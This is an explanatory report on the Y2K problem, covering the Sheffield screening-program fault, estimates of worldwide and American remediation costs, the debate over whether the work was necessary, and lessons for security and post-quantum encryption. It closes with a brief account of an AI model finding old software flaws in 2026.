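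The Sheffield fault took even less time to repair than some of these, once the right person looked for it. Almost all of the 20 weeks passed before anyone recognised that there was a fault. Chozos concludes that believable false results hide an error when people see them one at a time, and that experienced staff notice it only when the expected pattern fails to appear.

Other errors went unnoticed until they reached the public. In January 2001, about 3,000 residents of Multnomah County, Oregon, received summonses for jury duty in 1901. Court staff had entered the year as two digits and had not noticed that the computer supplied the wrong century. That month, Connecticut also sent duplicate car tax bills to 23,000 people whose registrations had come up for renewal in October and November 1999. The state blamed a Y2K fault that had recorded the cars twice, so the duplicates may have been in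 its records for about a year.

The mistakes in jury summonses and tax bills came to light because recipients could see them, but a woman could not see that her screening result was wrong. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how common such errors were, because some may have disappeared unnoticed when the program's owners replaced it.

The Sheffield laboratory could have found its error much sooner by counting its high-risk results. The Independent reports that about 4,000 women had the test while the program was faulty. According to the audit, the laboratory reported only about 2 per cent of results as high-risk, or roughly 80 women. With the 158 it missed, the total would have been about 238, or about 6 per cent. The nine hospitals together received about four high-risk results a week, when they should have received about 12.

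In two weeks, the laboratory would have expected 24 such results and seen eight. If such results arrive at random at a steady average rate, chance would produce eight or fewer in about one of every 6,600 two-week periods. Each nurse saw only her own hospital's share, but the laboratory had all the results. It could have spotted the shortfall by late January without knowing that the program was miscalculating the mothers' ages.

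## What the work cost and what the money bought

All totals for Y2K spending are estimates. In figures published in 2006, the market research firm IDC estimated that Americans had spent about $134 billion preparing for the rollover, out of about $308 billion worldwide. They then spent about $13 billion more in 2000 and 2001 repairing the faults that had not been prevented. Computerworld's *Y2K*, a tenth-anniversary retrospective, repeats these figures.

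### Forecasts and later estimates

The best-known forecast came from the consultancy Gartner, which expected the work to cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996) explains the higher figure. Gartner assumed that owners would check and rewrite all 575 billion lines of code in service at $1.10 a line, which comes to $632 billion.

The price of $1.10 per line was reasonable. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a report for the US Commerce Department, cites an estimate by the railway company Union Pacific that converting 12 million lines would take 200,000 hours, or one hour for every 60 lines. An hour's work would therefore cost $66, which is believable for a programmer's pay and overheads. The number of lines was less reliable, because owners retired some programs and left others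 alone.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Debunking Year 2000’s Computer Disaster*, Gartner's analysts admitted that the figure was little more than a guess, and the firm stood to profit from the problem because it helped clients design repair strategies. Most other forecasts were around $200 billion, and some were as low as $50 billion.

IDC asked companies what they were spending. Before the rollover, it forecast that Y2K work would cost $297 billion worldwide from 1995 to 2001, or 2.9 per cent of all IT spending in those years, according to Tech Monitor. ESJ's *The Y2K Drain* (1999) puts the American share at $122 billion. The worldwide forecast is within 4 per cent of IDC's figure from 2006, but this is weak confirmation because the same firm produced both.

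In November 1998, the Millennium Index put the total far higher, at $858 billion. PMI, the professional body for project managers, reported that organisations had already spent $494 billion by then. That is well above IDC's total for the whole job, so the two figures probably cover different things.

Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999) reports that Koskinen gave lower figures at a news conference early on 1 January 2000. His American figure matches the one in Brown and Campbell's report, which his Council had requested, so his figure is not independent evidence. His worldwide total is $108 billion below IDC's from 2006, and $74 billion of that gap is spending outside the United States.

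| Estimate | Worldwide ($ billion) | United States ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner's forecast | 300–600 | – |
| Millennium Index, November 1998 | 858 | – |
| IDC, early 1999 | just under 300 | 122 |
| IDC, October 1999 | – | 114 |
| Commerce Department, November 1999 | – | about 100 |
| Koskinen, 1 January 2000 | 200 | 100 |
| IDC, 2006 | 308 | 134, plus 13 for later repairs |

### American spending as a share of the economy

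Brown and Campbell compared two ways of estimating American costs. IDC surveyed 1,145 North American companies and 1,043 small businesses in early 1999. Analysts at the Federal Reserve used disclosures in listed companies' SEC filings. They estimated that business would spend $50 billion from 1998 to 2000, the federal government $10 billion, and state and local governments $5 billion.

The Federal Reserve's total is $65 billion, and IDC's figures for the same three years add up to $66 billion. The close agreement between two different methods is encouraging, but both totals may be too low. The Federal Reserve's analysts thought their method might understate business spending, and IDC left out legal fees and chips in equipment other than computers.

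The table divides IDC's October 1999 estimate for each year by American GDP, which was about $9 trillion a year. United Church of God's *Y2K-bug U.S. repair bill* takes that GDP figure from the Associated Press.

| Year | Y2K spending ($ billion) | Share of a $9 trillion GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.6 | 0.05% |
| 1996 | 15.5 | 0.17% |
| 1997 | 27.3 | 0.30% |
| 1998 | 31.9 | 0.35% |
| 1999 | 28.9 | 0.32% |
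| 2000 | 5.2 | 0.06% |
| 2001 | 0.6 | 0.01% |
| All seven years | 114.0 | 0.18% |

The economy grew during these years, so the early percentages are slightly too low and the late ones slightly too high. IDC's later total of $147 billion, which includes repairs after the rollover, raises the average to 0.23 per cent. Dividing $114 billion by a single year's GDP would give 1.3 per cent, making the yearly burden look seven times as heavy as it was.

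Much of this money paid for finding the faults and testing the repairs. Brown and Campbell write that this work cost more than the repairs themselves, and that some experts put testing alone at up to half of the total.

### The federal bill and New Zealand's total

According to GAO, the US government's estimate of its own Y2K costs nearly quadrupled, from $2.3 billion in February 1997, the month OMB issued *Getting Federal Computers Ready for 2000* (1997), to $8.7 billion in May 1999.

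OMB estimated in June 1999 that federal Y2K work would cost $8.05 billion over fiscal years 1996 to 2000. *OMB says Y2K cost estimate now tops $8 billion* (Saldarini, 1999) reports that agencies had spent $3.5 billion of this by the end of 1998; the rest was a forecast. OMB raised the total to $8.4 billion that December, according to *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (Government Executive, 1999). Young's *Reflection on Y2K* gives $8.34 billion, from OMB's report of early 2000.

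For the last figure, OMB relied on what the agencies told it, and most of them had not kept proper accounts. When GAO looked into this in spring 1999, seven of the 24 major agencies tracked their yearly Y2K spending, five only estimated it, nine did not track it and three refused to answer, according to Route Fifty's *GAO* (1999).

Barton, the New Zealand Herald's IT editor, put spending across all of New Zealand, including by companies, at NZ$1.2 billion, or about US$630 million at the January 2000 exchange rate. That is roughly US$165 for each of the country's 3.8 million or so people, less than half the $365 that Brown and Campbell calculated for each American. Barton gave the figure while asking whether the spending had been necessary, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

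### Why no total is firm

Suppose a hospital bought a new billing system for $1 million in 1998 because the old one could not handle dates in 2000. The old system would otherwise have lasted until 2001. The hospital could call the whole $1 million a Y2K cost. If such systems normally last ten years, it could instead count only $300,000, for the three years of use it lost from the old one.

OMB's early estimates excluded regular maintenance and replacements that federal agencies had already planned, according to Nextgov's *Year 2000 solutions are fighting time and money* (1997). IDC's survey included hardware and software bought for Y2K, so adding its figures to OMB's would mix two definitions. Brown and Campbell warned that Y2K work was often hard to separate from normal maintenance and upgrades. They were confident only that American spending would be at least $50 billion, and thought it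 unlikely to exceed $150 billion.

Staff time causes a similar difficulty. Continuum Health Partners, a New York hospital group, had 37 people working full-time on Y2K for two years. A company that moves its existing programmers to Y2K pays the same salaries as before but loses the work they would otherwise have done. ESJ pointed out that the published totals did not seem to include the value of that lost work. IDC found that companies were dropping other computer projects to pay for Y2K, so total spending on computers must have risen by less than the Y2K figures suggest.

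Managers also had a reason to describe ordinary purchases as Y2K work, since directors who had refused to replace old equipment would now approve the spending. Michael Israel, whose firm managed Continuum's project, told Computerworld that he did not expect another chance to say "we need a blank check to get everything up to date". Continuum's chief financial officer approved $20 million without hesitation, and the hospitals got rid of 285 original IBM PC ATs. Many such machines needed only a new date set by hand, so replacing them was partly Y2K work and partly an overdue upgrade, and the accounts cannot show how much of the money went to each.

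The same suspicion arose in Washington, where the office of House majority leader Dick Armey claimed GAO had discovered that agencies spent some Y2K money on other things. OMB's spokeswoman called the claim "pure fiction". GAO did report that agencies planned to use part of their emergency funds to replace personal computers and network equipment. Those purchases could be legitimate, but an agency that wanted a general upgrade would buy the same things.

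### The spending that IDC called waste

In January 2000 IDC estimated how much organisations had overspent. Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* gives the breakdown.

| What IDC counted as overspending | United States ($ billion) | Worldwide ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for extra staff over New Year | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Contingency planning | 8.6 | 19.9 |
| Repairs | 20–30 | 40–50 |
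| Total | 31–41 | 66–76 |

The $40 billion sometimes quoted for the waste is therefore near the top of the American range. IDC had surveyed 10,000 organisations in 17 countries and combined the answers with its data on 52 countries' reliance on computers. John Gantz, who led the IDC team, said results in countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam gave a good idea of what would have happened elsewhere with less preparation. Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers* quotes him as concluding, "It looks like we spent too much."

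The judgment on repairs, the largest item, depends on that comparison. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, objected that those countries relied much less on technology. Barton's *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers* reports that he also compared complaints about the cost to regretting a fire insurance premium because the house had not burned down. The insurance argument is strongest for the extra staff and contingency plans, because organisations had to pay for both before they knew whether they would need them. It is weaker for repairs to systems that an owner could have examined and found harmless. IDC also had a reputation to defend, since it had been telling clients for two years that Y2K would not be catastrophic.

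Leon Kappelman of the University of North Texas replied that $41 billion was a smaller share of the total than ordinary computer projects waste. He reasoned that about a quarter of such projects deliver nothing, and a quarter of IDC's worldwide Y2K total would be almost $71 billion (Hoffman and King, 2000, *Execs back Y2K spending all the way*).

But he was comparing American waste with worldwide spending. His own figures imply a worldwide total of about $284 billion. IDC's estimate of worldwide waste, $66–76 billion, is 23 to 27 per cent of that total, about the same as his normal rate. The American waste is above that rate, at 27 to 36 per cent of the $114 billion that IDC had estimated for the United States. The two rates also measure different things, because a project that delivers nothing is not the same as a repair that works but was unnecessary.

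Hoffman and King interviewed a dozen executives and computer managers, who denied overspending but were defending budgets their own companies had approved. Tom Giammo, a former associate director at GAO, said in Nextgov's *Lessons learned* that agencies had acted on emotion and that proper risk management would have saved considerable money, but he did not say how much.

### What else the money bought

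The inventories are the best-documented side benefit. One British customs region, for example, had cut its local systems, a result someone could check. GAO asked all 24 major American agencies what they had learned and received formal reports from nine. Those nine credited Y2K work with better inventories, testing and contingency plans, but GAO said it had not assessed whether their reports were valid.

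There is also good evidence that organisations retired old equipment. New York Presbyterian Hospital, for example, checked more than 57,000 medical devices and discarded many. It is much harder to show that this left organisations better off overall. Brown and Campbell thought Y2K had diverted money from investments that would have raised productivity, although early purchases of better equipment made up for some of the loss.

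Companies bought some of the new equipment earlier than they otherwise would have. Everest, in *Y2K Tsunami?*, recalls that investment in information technology "completely dried up" after the rollover. Companies that had replaced their computers in 1999 had less reason to buy more in 2001, but technology shares also collapsed from March 2000, so Y2K was not the only cause of the drop in investment.

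A few benefits were specific. In March 1999, the medical equipment maker Medtronic set up a website where hospitals and patients could look up its devices, and it planned to keep the site running. Claims about better management were vaguer. Anne Reed, the Agriculture Department's chief information officer, said Y2K had created partnerships between managers and technical staff, and predicted they would last. But in September 2000, GAO complained that nobody had taken over the Council's role, which suggests that at least some of the cooperation had not lasted.

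IDC counted $8.6 billion of American spending on contingency plans as waste, while GAO listed the plans among the lasting benefits. A plan that nobody needed in January 2000 could still be useful in a later emergency if its owner kept it up to date.

Some people credit backup networks and sites set up for Y2K, along with companies' contingency plans, with helping to keep New York's subway, telephones and financial transactions running after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The claim is plausible, but confirming it would require identifying the sites that took over that day and showing that their owners had built them because of Y2K. Banks had other reasons to build them, including the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center.

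## Was the effort needed?

To count repairs as waste, IDC had to assume that their owners could have done without them. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) goes further, arguing that most of the money spent specifically on compliance was wasted, although it prevented some fairly minor problems. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had written newspaper articles in 1999 doubting that Y2K would do much harm.

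### Compared with what?

One alternative to the Y2K remediation effort was fix on failure, which meant repairing systems only after they broke. Another was a smaller programme that repaired mission-critical systems in advance and left the rest to fix on failure. Hardly anyone proposed leaving broken systems unrepaired. Quiggin writes mostly about fix on failure but recommends the smaller programme. In *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, an essay published 25 years after the rollover, he told programmers that for large organisations whose mission-critical systems needed correct dates, "Y2K was a big deal and the remediation effort was a success".

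Both sides therefore wanted some repairs in advance but disagreed about which. Quiggin would have repaired only a few systems beforehand, those that must respond continuously to new data, such as an aircraft's navigation computer. Payroll, billing and tax programs, which typically run at intervals, would mostly have waited. One reader of his essay objected that banks and tax offices might have miscalculated capital gains tax, and that preventing this meant reading millions of lines of COBOL. Quiggin replied that such calculations go wrong all the time and that people mostly correct them afterwards. Much of the old mainframe code did this kind of work, so whether a large part of the spending was necessary depends on who is right.

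The answer also depends on the date from which one judges. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded that the effort had been justified, but it based this on testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999. It may have been right to act on what it knew then, even if many of the repairs proved unnecessary. Quiggin thinks the evidence in early 1999 should have been enough to change course. However, IDC estimated that Americans had already spent about $79 billion of their $114 billion by the end of 1998, so changing course then could have saved no more than about 30 per cent.

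### Why a quiet New Year settles little

In *The last word on Y2K*, Arthur (2000) tells a parable about a German town that hears, just before the year 1000, that rats are coming. The town hires rat preventers at great expense, and no rats appear. The city fathers then complain that they paid a fortune over rats that did not exist. The absence of rats does not show whether they are right or whether the preventers kept the rats away.

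A small calculation explains why. Suppose someone thought before the rollover that there was a 50 per cent chance that unrepaired systems would cause serious disruption. If the danger was real, suppose the repairs had a 90 per cent chance of preventing it. If there was no danger, a quiet New Year was certain. After a quiet New Year, the chance that the danger had been real is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1) = 47 per cent,

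so the night has taught this person almost nothing. The UK government's review reported that "the hard work paid off" because Britain had no significant problems, but Britain would also have had none if the work had been pointless.

Organisations that made no repairs are much more informative than those that did. If the danger was real, they might have had only a 10 per cent chance of escaping serious disruption. When they escape, the chance that the danger was real falls from 50 per cent to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or 9 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the reasoning explains why sceptics talk so much about Italy and small firms. The argument works only if those organisations made no repairs and depended on their computers as much as everyone else.

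Clock tests offered a more direct answer. A reader commenting on *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a forum post about Thomas's lecture, points out that these tests let people see what would happen if they did nothing. An organisation could have tested its unrepaired programs this way and counted the serious errors.

Anderson, who taught computer security at Cambridge, complained in *The Millennium Bug* (1999), three weeks before the rollover, that many organisations had spent a fortune and refused to share their findings. Governments did little to collect the evidence afterwards. Y2K work cost an estimated A$12 billion across Australia, but the official account of it was 17 pages long and, according to Quiggin, did not compare costs with benefits.

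### Italy, Russia and South Korea

Some advocates of repair had predicted serious disruption in unprepared countries. On 8 November 1999, Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the rollover. The American and Australian governments announced plans to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some countries. None of these countries suffered serious disruption. This counts heavily in the sceptics' favour, because the forecasters had named the places beforehand.

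Italy is the usual example. Its official Y2K body, whose head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was, first met in February 1999. But spending is a better measure of repairs than public awareness, because a bank can repair its computers without its customers knowing about the problem. Thomas quotes IDC spending estimates that the International Y2K Cooperation Center published in February 2000. To allow for the size of each country, the Center divided spending by the number of telephone lines, a rough substitute for the number of computers.

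| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines in 1997 | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Italy therefore spent about half as much per line as the United States in 1999, which doesn't fit Quiggin's description of Europe's efforts as "little or nothing". But comparing 1999 alone overstates the relative spending of a country that started late. If Italy had spent nothing before 1999, its total per line would be about 15 per cent of the American total. The actual figure was probably between 15 and 50 per cent.

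Quiggin also writes that the Italians confined their repairs to critical systems. If so, they carried out roughly the smaller programme he recommends, and their experience is good evidence for it. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if Italian banks and power companies had waited for their systems to fail.

The claim about other countries is harder to check. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* says that Russia, China and small African nations spent little and had few problems, and other sceptics add South Korea. Thomas gives no IDC spending figures for any of these countries. Anderson wrote that companies in South Korea and the Czech Republic were doing nothing while BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums, but he was writing before the rollover and relying on what his contacts had told him. The Senate committee later suspected that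 outsiders had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999.

Low spending also did not necessarily mean few repairs. Thomas reports that the cost of repairing a line of code fell from between $1 and $2 in 1996 to a few pennies because automated tools improved. At five cents a line, a late starter could convert 22 times as much code per dollar as Gartner had assumed. Testing costs did not fall as much, so the real advantage was smaller.

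Many owners abroad saved money by setting their systems' clocks back. The Senate committee believed that most repairs outside the United States were of this kind and would need replacing later. A factory with its clock set to 1972 could run through January 2000 without reaching the date that triggered the flaw, so it might be mistaken for an unrepaired system that had survived.

Official reports of failures were incomplete too. The committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Canada, reported no incidents on the Center's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. A lack of reports from Russia would therefore be weak evidence that its offices had no trouble. It is much better evidence that electricity and telephones kept working, because a government could not easily hide a national power cut.

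### Did the unprepared inherit other people's repairs?

Defenders of the remediation work often reply that countries such as Russia depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that less advanced countries should have had the worst trouble, because they relied on older mainframes and code. This second argument is weaker, since a country that had bought few computers in the 1970s would have had little code from that decade to repair.

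A better reply, made in The Conversation, is that suppliers distributed patches worldwide, so preparation by some organizations also protected others that had not prepared. If an American bank persuaded a software company to correct its accounting package, a shop in Seoul could receive the correction in the next routine update without checking its own software for date errors.

Quiggin objects that advocates of repair had insisted owners must check vast numbers of individual devices, which a supplier's patch could not have done for them. He also asks why Australia should not have waited, as Italy did, if waiting was so cheap. The first objection is sound for equipment that suppliers could not update. The second is reasonable for one country but fails as advice to everyone, because someone had to make the repairs first.

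In Anderson's own experience at Cambridge University, scanners and other major equipment would have failed without patches, which the manufacturers delivered in time. He thought they would surely have been sued otherwise. In the 1980s he had also worked for a bank that was installing an American accounting package with thousands of small modifications. His manager warned in 1986 that the package stored years as two digits. The 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before the end of 1999, followed by 90-day deposits, and by the rollover even current accounts would stop working.

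The bank's directors had already approved the package and would not reverse the decision. According to Anderson, the bank eventually spent a fortune on the problem. The supplier had a compliant version, but the bank could not install it without first removing most of its own modifications. Suppliers' repairs were therefore most useful to small owners with standard software. A large organisation that had written or altered its programs still had to do much of the work itself.

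### Small firms and schools

About 1.5 million of the more than 23 million small firms in the United States reportedly did no Y2K work. On Monday 3 January 2000, the Small Business Administration received around 40 calls from businesses with computer trouble, about as many as on an ordinary day, and none of the problems was critical.

How much this proves depends on how many firms would have called. Suppose one in 1,000 of those with a critical failure would have phoned the agency that day. By the rule applied earlier to failures that owners might not report, the absence of such calls puts the limit on the failure rate at about

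3 ÷ (0.001 × 1,500,000) = 0.2 per cent,

or 3,000 firms. If only one in 100,000 would have called, the limit rises to 20 per cent, and the calls are almost useless as evidence. A firm with a broken till would probably have phoned its supplier first. Programs that ran only at the end of the month had not yet had a chance to fail either.

The President's Council offered another explanation for the lack of reports, which is that firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly. In surveys before the rollover, more than 70 per cent of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, nearly all of them unknown to the public. This evidence supports Quiggin's conclusion that most small businesses had used fix on failure successfully. It also shows that the flaw was common, though not necessarily dangerous.

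Anderson had reached a similar view before the rollover, so he cannot have been wise after the event. Cambridge University had about 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which he treated as a sample of small and medium-sized organisations. They treated patients, ran laboratories, fed students and even flew aircraft. Most of their systems were fine, and he sorted the faulty ones into five groups:

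- Systems that needed only a new date after the rollover, mostly PCs.
- Systems whose fault did not matter to their users, such as a heart monitor that would put the wrong date on its tape.
- Instruments that researchers had built, where a late repair would inconvenience only the researchers.
- Systems that suppliers had patched in time.
- Systems that the university had to replace, including two door-entry systems and three intruder alarms.

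Anderson concluded that none of the faults found by then would have seriously affected the university's business, even if it had ignored them until January. He described the small-business owner who did nothing as acting "quite rationally". He thought most of the survey's mistakes exaggerated the problem. For example, several departments asked to replace PC models that others planned to keep and reset by hand, and one asked for a new microwave oven for its staffroom.

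His judgment assumed that somebody would be available to repair the faults in January and that suppliers would have patches ready. A university can also postpone its work if its systems fail, which a hospital or a grocer cannot do. Anderson pointed out that Cambridge could send its students home and teach the term later, as it had done during the plague.

Some small firms also passed the cost of waiting on to others, as the shops with the outdated card-processing program did to their customers.

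Schools are weaker evidence that the effort was unnecessary than they first appear. On 1 September 1999, only 28 per cent of American schools had made their mission-critical systems compliant, and a government report predicted trouble with payrolls, student records and building safety. Quiggin reports few problems, if any, when schools reopened in January. But schools had four months left after the survey, and the other 72 per cent may have included schools with only one unfinished system. Many schools could also have kept paper records for a week, so they probably needed less work in the first place.

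### The failures that should have come in 1999

Some systems process future dates and had to handle the year 2000 before it arrived, so a serious problem should have caused some failures in 1999. Forecasters expected around a quarter of all failures before the rollover. Quiggin cites Gartner's higher estimate of 35 per cent for 1999, which implies nearly two failures in 2000 for each one in 1999. He reasons that because nobody had reported a failure in a critical system during 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs.

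His estimate is reasonable, but by the same rule as for the small firms, a year without failures is compatible with an expected total of up to three. Three expected failures in 1999 would imply between five and six in 2000 at Gartner's ratio, or nine if only a quarter of all failures were due before the rollover. Even nine critical failures would have been far from the collapse that some people predicted, so most of his argument still holds.

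A bigger difficulty is that machines that used only the current date could not fail until the rollover, so the success of loan and budget programs was weak evidence about those machines. Owners had also tried to repair the programs that would fail first, so there were fewer failures in 1999 than there would otherwise have been.

Quiggin gives a partial answer in *An echo of Y2K* (2009). He points out that many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they had completed their repairs. If unrepaired accounting programs had been about to fail on a large scale, some of those organisations should have had serious trouble. The lack of such trouble suggests that many accounting errors were easy to tolerate or correct.

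The satellite navigation system GPS provided another rehearsal in August 1999, when its week counter returned to zero. Quiggin writes that the smooth reset supported the sceptics, but he also agrees that fixing GPS was important. The result therefore fits both his forecast that little would go wrong and the programmers' claim that repairs had prevented trouble.

### Faults that testers did find

Defects found before the rollover are better evidence of the danger than how little went wrong afterwards. Thomas reports that the British Ministry of Defence found a fault in the Rapier anti-aircraft missile's activation equipment that would have made the system inoperable. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have caused ships to lose steering control, and others that would have disabled fire detection. BP Exploration told its consultants that a single error on its oil platforms had justified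 the whole Y2K programme.

These reports vary in reliability. The ministry had little reason to invent a weakness in Britain's air defence, but the BP story reached Thomas through his own consultants, who had found the error and sold the service. All are selected cases, because people rarely repeat stories about tests that found nothing. They show that some systems would have failed without repair, but not how many others needed no work. At Kraft, nearly all the controllers passed.

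A failed test also does not show how much harm a real failure would have done. The Swedish reactor shut down when its operators changed the date, as a reactor should when its controls go wrong. Quiggin notes that engineers design critical equipment to fail safely, such as level-crossing gates that drop when they lose power. A ship that loses its steering has no equally safe fallback, so its owner had a much stronger reason to look for the fault beforehand.

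### When waiting works

Fix on failure is the normal way to handle most software errors. It works if someone notices the error before it does much damage and a programmer is free to repair it soon. A system that stops with an error message usually meets the first condition, but the screening program in Sheffield did not, because it produced believable wrong answers for months.

Whether programmers would have been free to fix a failed system depends on how many others failed at the same time. Suppose a company has ten programmers and 200 programs with two-digit years, and each program takes one programmer two weeks to repair. Repairing them all takes 40 weeks. The company could schedule that work before the rollover, but if all 200 programs had stopped on 1 January, the last department would have waited until October for its repair.

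But if only one program in ten failed badly, the company could have repaired just those 20 in four weeks and avoided 90 per cent of the repair work. Quiggin expected failures in financial systems to be spread over time, because some programs work with future dates and others with past ones, and this would have shortened the queue for repairs further. The answer depends on the share of programs that would have failed badly, and no one published a reliable figure for it.

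Organisations may also have been better able to survive without computers than people thought. Anderson had advised companies on disaster recovery, and he recalls papers claiming that the average firm would not survive the loss of its computers. Computer manufacturers, who could sell a worried customer two mainframes instead of one, sponsored this research. In the early 1990s, an IRA bomb in Bishopsgate destroyed the systems of hundreds of London firms. Some banks could not reach their data for days, but reportedly none of the firms went out of business.

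The bomb is an encouraging precedent only up to a point, because the firms it affected could buy new hardware and run their old programs on it. After a date failure, the old programs would fail on new hardware too, and firms could not recover until someone repaired the code.

### Who was judging

Most of the people who know what the repairs achieved did them, ordered them or sold them. Thomas had led Deloitte's Y2K business, and the British and American governments were reviewing their own programmes. Their accounts may still be true. Thomas himself writes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, partly to sell more, and that admission is more useful than a general claim of success. Their reports of particular faults are also better evidence than their verdicts on the whole effort, because a fault leaves records that an outsider could in principle check.

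Quiggin thinks the spending can be explained without a conspiracy. A manager who recommended fix on failure would get little credit for saving money but a great deal of blame if a system failed, while one who recommended full remediation was safe, since he could attribute a quiet New Year to his own work. Predictions of social collapse by survivalists and religious writers also helped officials see themselves as the sensible centre and treat the sceptics as extremists on the other side.

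He adds that companies in English-speaking countries feared lawsuits, and believes that suits against unprepared companies were almost certain to succeed. Most of the claimants who lost the early American cases had sued before suffering any damage, so we cannot infer from those cases how a jury would have treated a company whose neglect had caused a disaster. Managers could still act on their fear of lawsuits without knowing how likely they were to lose.

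The sceptics also had a stake in the answer. Quiggin had publicly predicted that little would happen, and later judged whether he had been right. He concedes that hardly anyone on either side has changed their mind in 25 years. Anderson, however, did change his mind. In July 1998 he estimated a 5 per cent chance of serious national disruption in Britain and only a 20 per cent chance that Y2K would do no measurable economic damage. The possibility of chaos had influenced his decision in 1996 to buy a secluded house with a well and a wood-fired stove. He became more optimistic after looking at what was actually failing, which makes him one of the more believable witnesses.

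### Old business systems, small firms and embedded devices

The case for repairing the large old systems of banks, insurers and government departments in advance is good. Their programs used dates constantly, and changes made over the years often meant that these organisations could not simply install a supplier's new version. Anderson's bank would have faced failures in one type of account after another. One reader of Quiggin's essay who had worked on a Y2K project thought that Australia's welfare system might have failed to pay large numbers of people, perhaps for hours or days. He was guessing, but a government would have had good reason not to take that risk. It is less clear that every program in these organisations needed the same treatment, since a program that only produced reports for managers could have been repaired later.

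Most small firms probably needed to do very little. They could install their suppliers' updates, reset a few clocks in January and call for help if something broke. Quiggin's argument is stronger here, and official campaigns aimed at every small business probably caused much needless worry. But the firms that waited relied on suppliers who had already repaired their products, partly because auditors and large customers had demanded it. The firms' good luck therefore doesn't show that the suppliers should have waited too.

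Early fears about embedded devices were badly exaggerated. Quiggin argues that few of them depended on the right date, because replacing the battery can reset the clock, so a device that needed the correct date would have failed long before 2000. His argument does not cover every industrial computer, as the shutdown at Tiwai Point shows, and it was sensible to check a ship's steering. But at a government body that mainly produced reports, where Quiggin sat on the board, the recommended checks extended to the microwave ovens.

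## Known flaws that have no deadline

*Managing ICT Risk*, part of a National Academies study that draws on interviews with people who did the US Air Force's Y2K work, reports that staff at one base spent months checking an inventory that included a Toyota Land Cruiser. The study also examines why so little of the Y2K work carried over to computer security, where the Air Force knew it had weaknesses but had no deadline for fixing them.

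### The Air Force with and without a date

Senior officers could not find out how likely a Y2K failure was, so they refused to accept any risk. One audit agency wanted staff to check anything that used power. Computer managers spent days answering questions about low-priority systems whose users would have switched to pencil and paper after a failure. Nobody could prove that the risk was zero, so staff kept looking for more to do until the rollover. A security programme run this way would never end, because it has no such date.

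After Y2K, the Air Force made little formal effort to use what it had built. One reason was that its security offices dealt with hostile threats, and no adversary had caused Y2K. The Air Force assigned the protection of critical infrastructure to its communications and computer staff, although Y2K had shown that such problems concerned the whole organisation. The interviewees had an interest in getting more money and attention for their own work, but GAO made a similar complaint about civilian agencies in September 2000.

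The Air Force's contingency plans show the effect of a fixed date more clearly than its security work does, because the security work also had to deal with an enemy. Units already had contingency plans before Y2K, and the plans were worth having, but units gave them very low priority and rarely reviewed them, and some could not find theirs. As the rollover approached, everyone knew when the plans might be needed, and Air Force leaders had them revised and extended to cover the links between units.

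Having an enemy also changes how useful some Y2K methods are. A complete inventory helps defenders see what to protect, but it can also help attackers choose targets, so some officers saw a case for classifying the Air Force's list. Variety in software mostly meant extra work during Y2K, but in security it offers some protection, because an attacker who finds a hole in a standard program can get in wherever that program runs.

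### Encryption and the dates officials chose

Officials have tried to set their own deadline for fixing one known flaw, the vulnerability of widely used encryption to quantum computers. Much of the encryption that protects internet traffic relies on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve them. No such computer is known to exist, and nobody knows when one will be built.

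A White House memorandum of May 2022 set a target of reducing this risk as far as feasible by 2035. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published the first three replacement standards in August 2024. In March 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to find out where they used the old methods by 2028, replace them in the most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. In late 2026, an organisation on that timetable would still be in what GAO called the assessment phase.

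Replacing encryption after a quantum computer can break it would do more lasting harm than fixing a Y2K flaw after the rollover. A company that repaired its payroll program in February 2000 had a working payroll again. But an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them once such a computer exists, and new encryption will not protect those copies. Suppose a hospital takes eight years to replace its encryption, finishing in 2034, and must keep patients' records secret for 25 years. Records it sends just before finishing must stay secret until 2059. If someone builds the computer in 2045, an eavesdropper who copied records sent with the old encryption after 2020 could read them before their 25 years are up.

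An official target lets managers plan budgets and measure progress, as the 2000 rollover did, but officials can postpone it, and its arrival doesn't cause anything to fail. A false claim of encryption readiness in 2035 might go undiscovered for years, unlike one about Y2K in December 1999, because a spy who can read an agency's messages has good reason to keep that secret.

### The flaws that AI found

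In 2026 software owners faced many more known flaws, with no common deadline for fixing them. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could search code for security flaws and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model and said they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026).

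Mythos found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls and servers, since 1998. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon* reports that finding it and several dozen other issues took two days and about $20,000 of computing power. Niels Provos, who wrote the flawed code as a doctoral student, said most hackers would not have looked at it because they would have assumed others already had.

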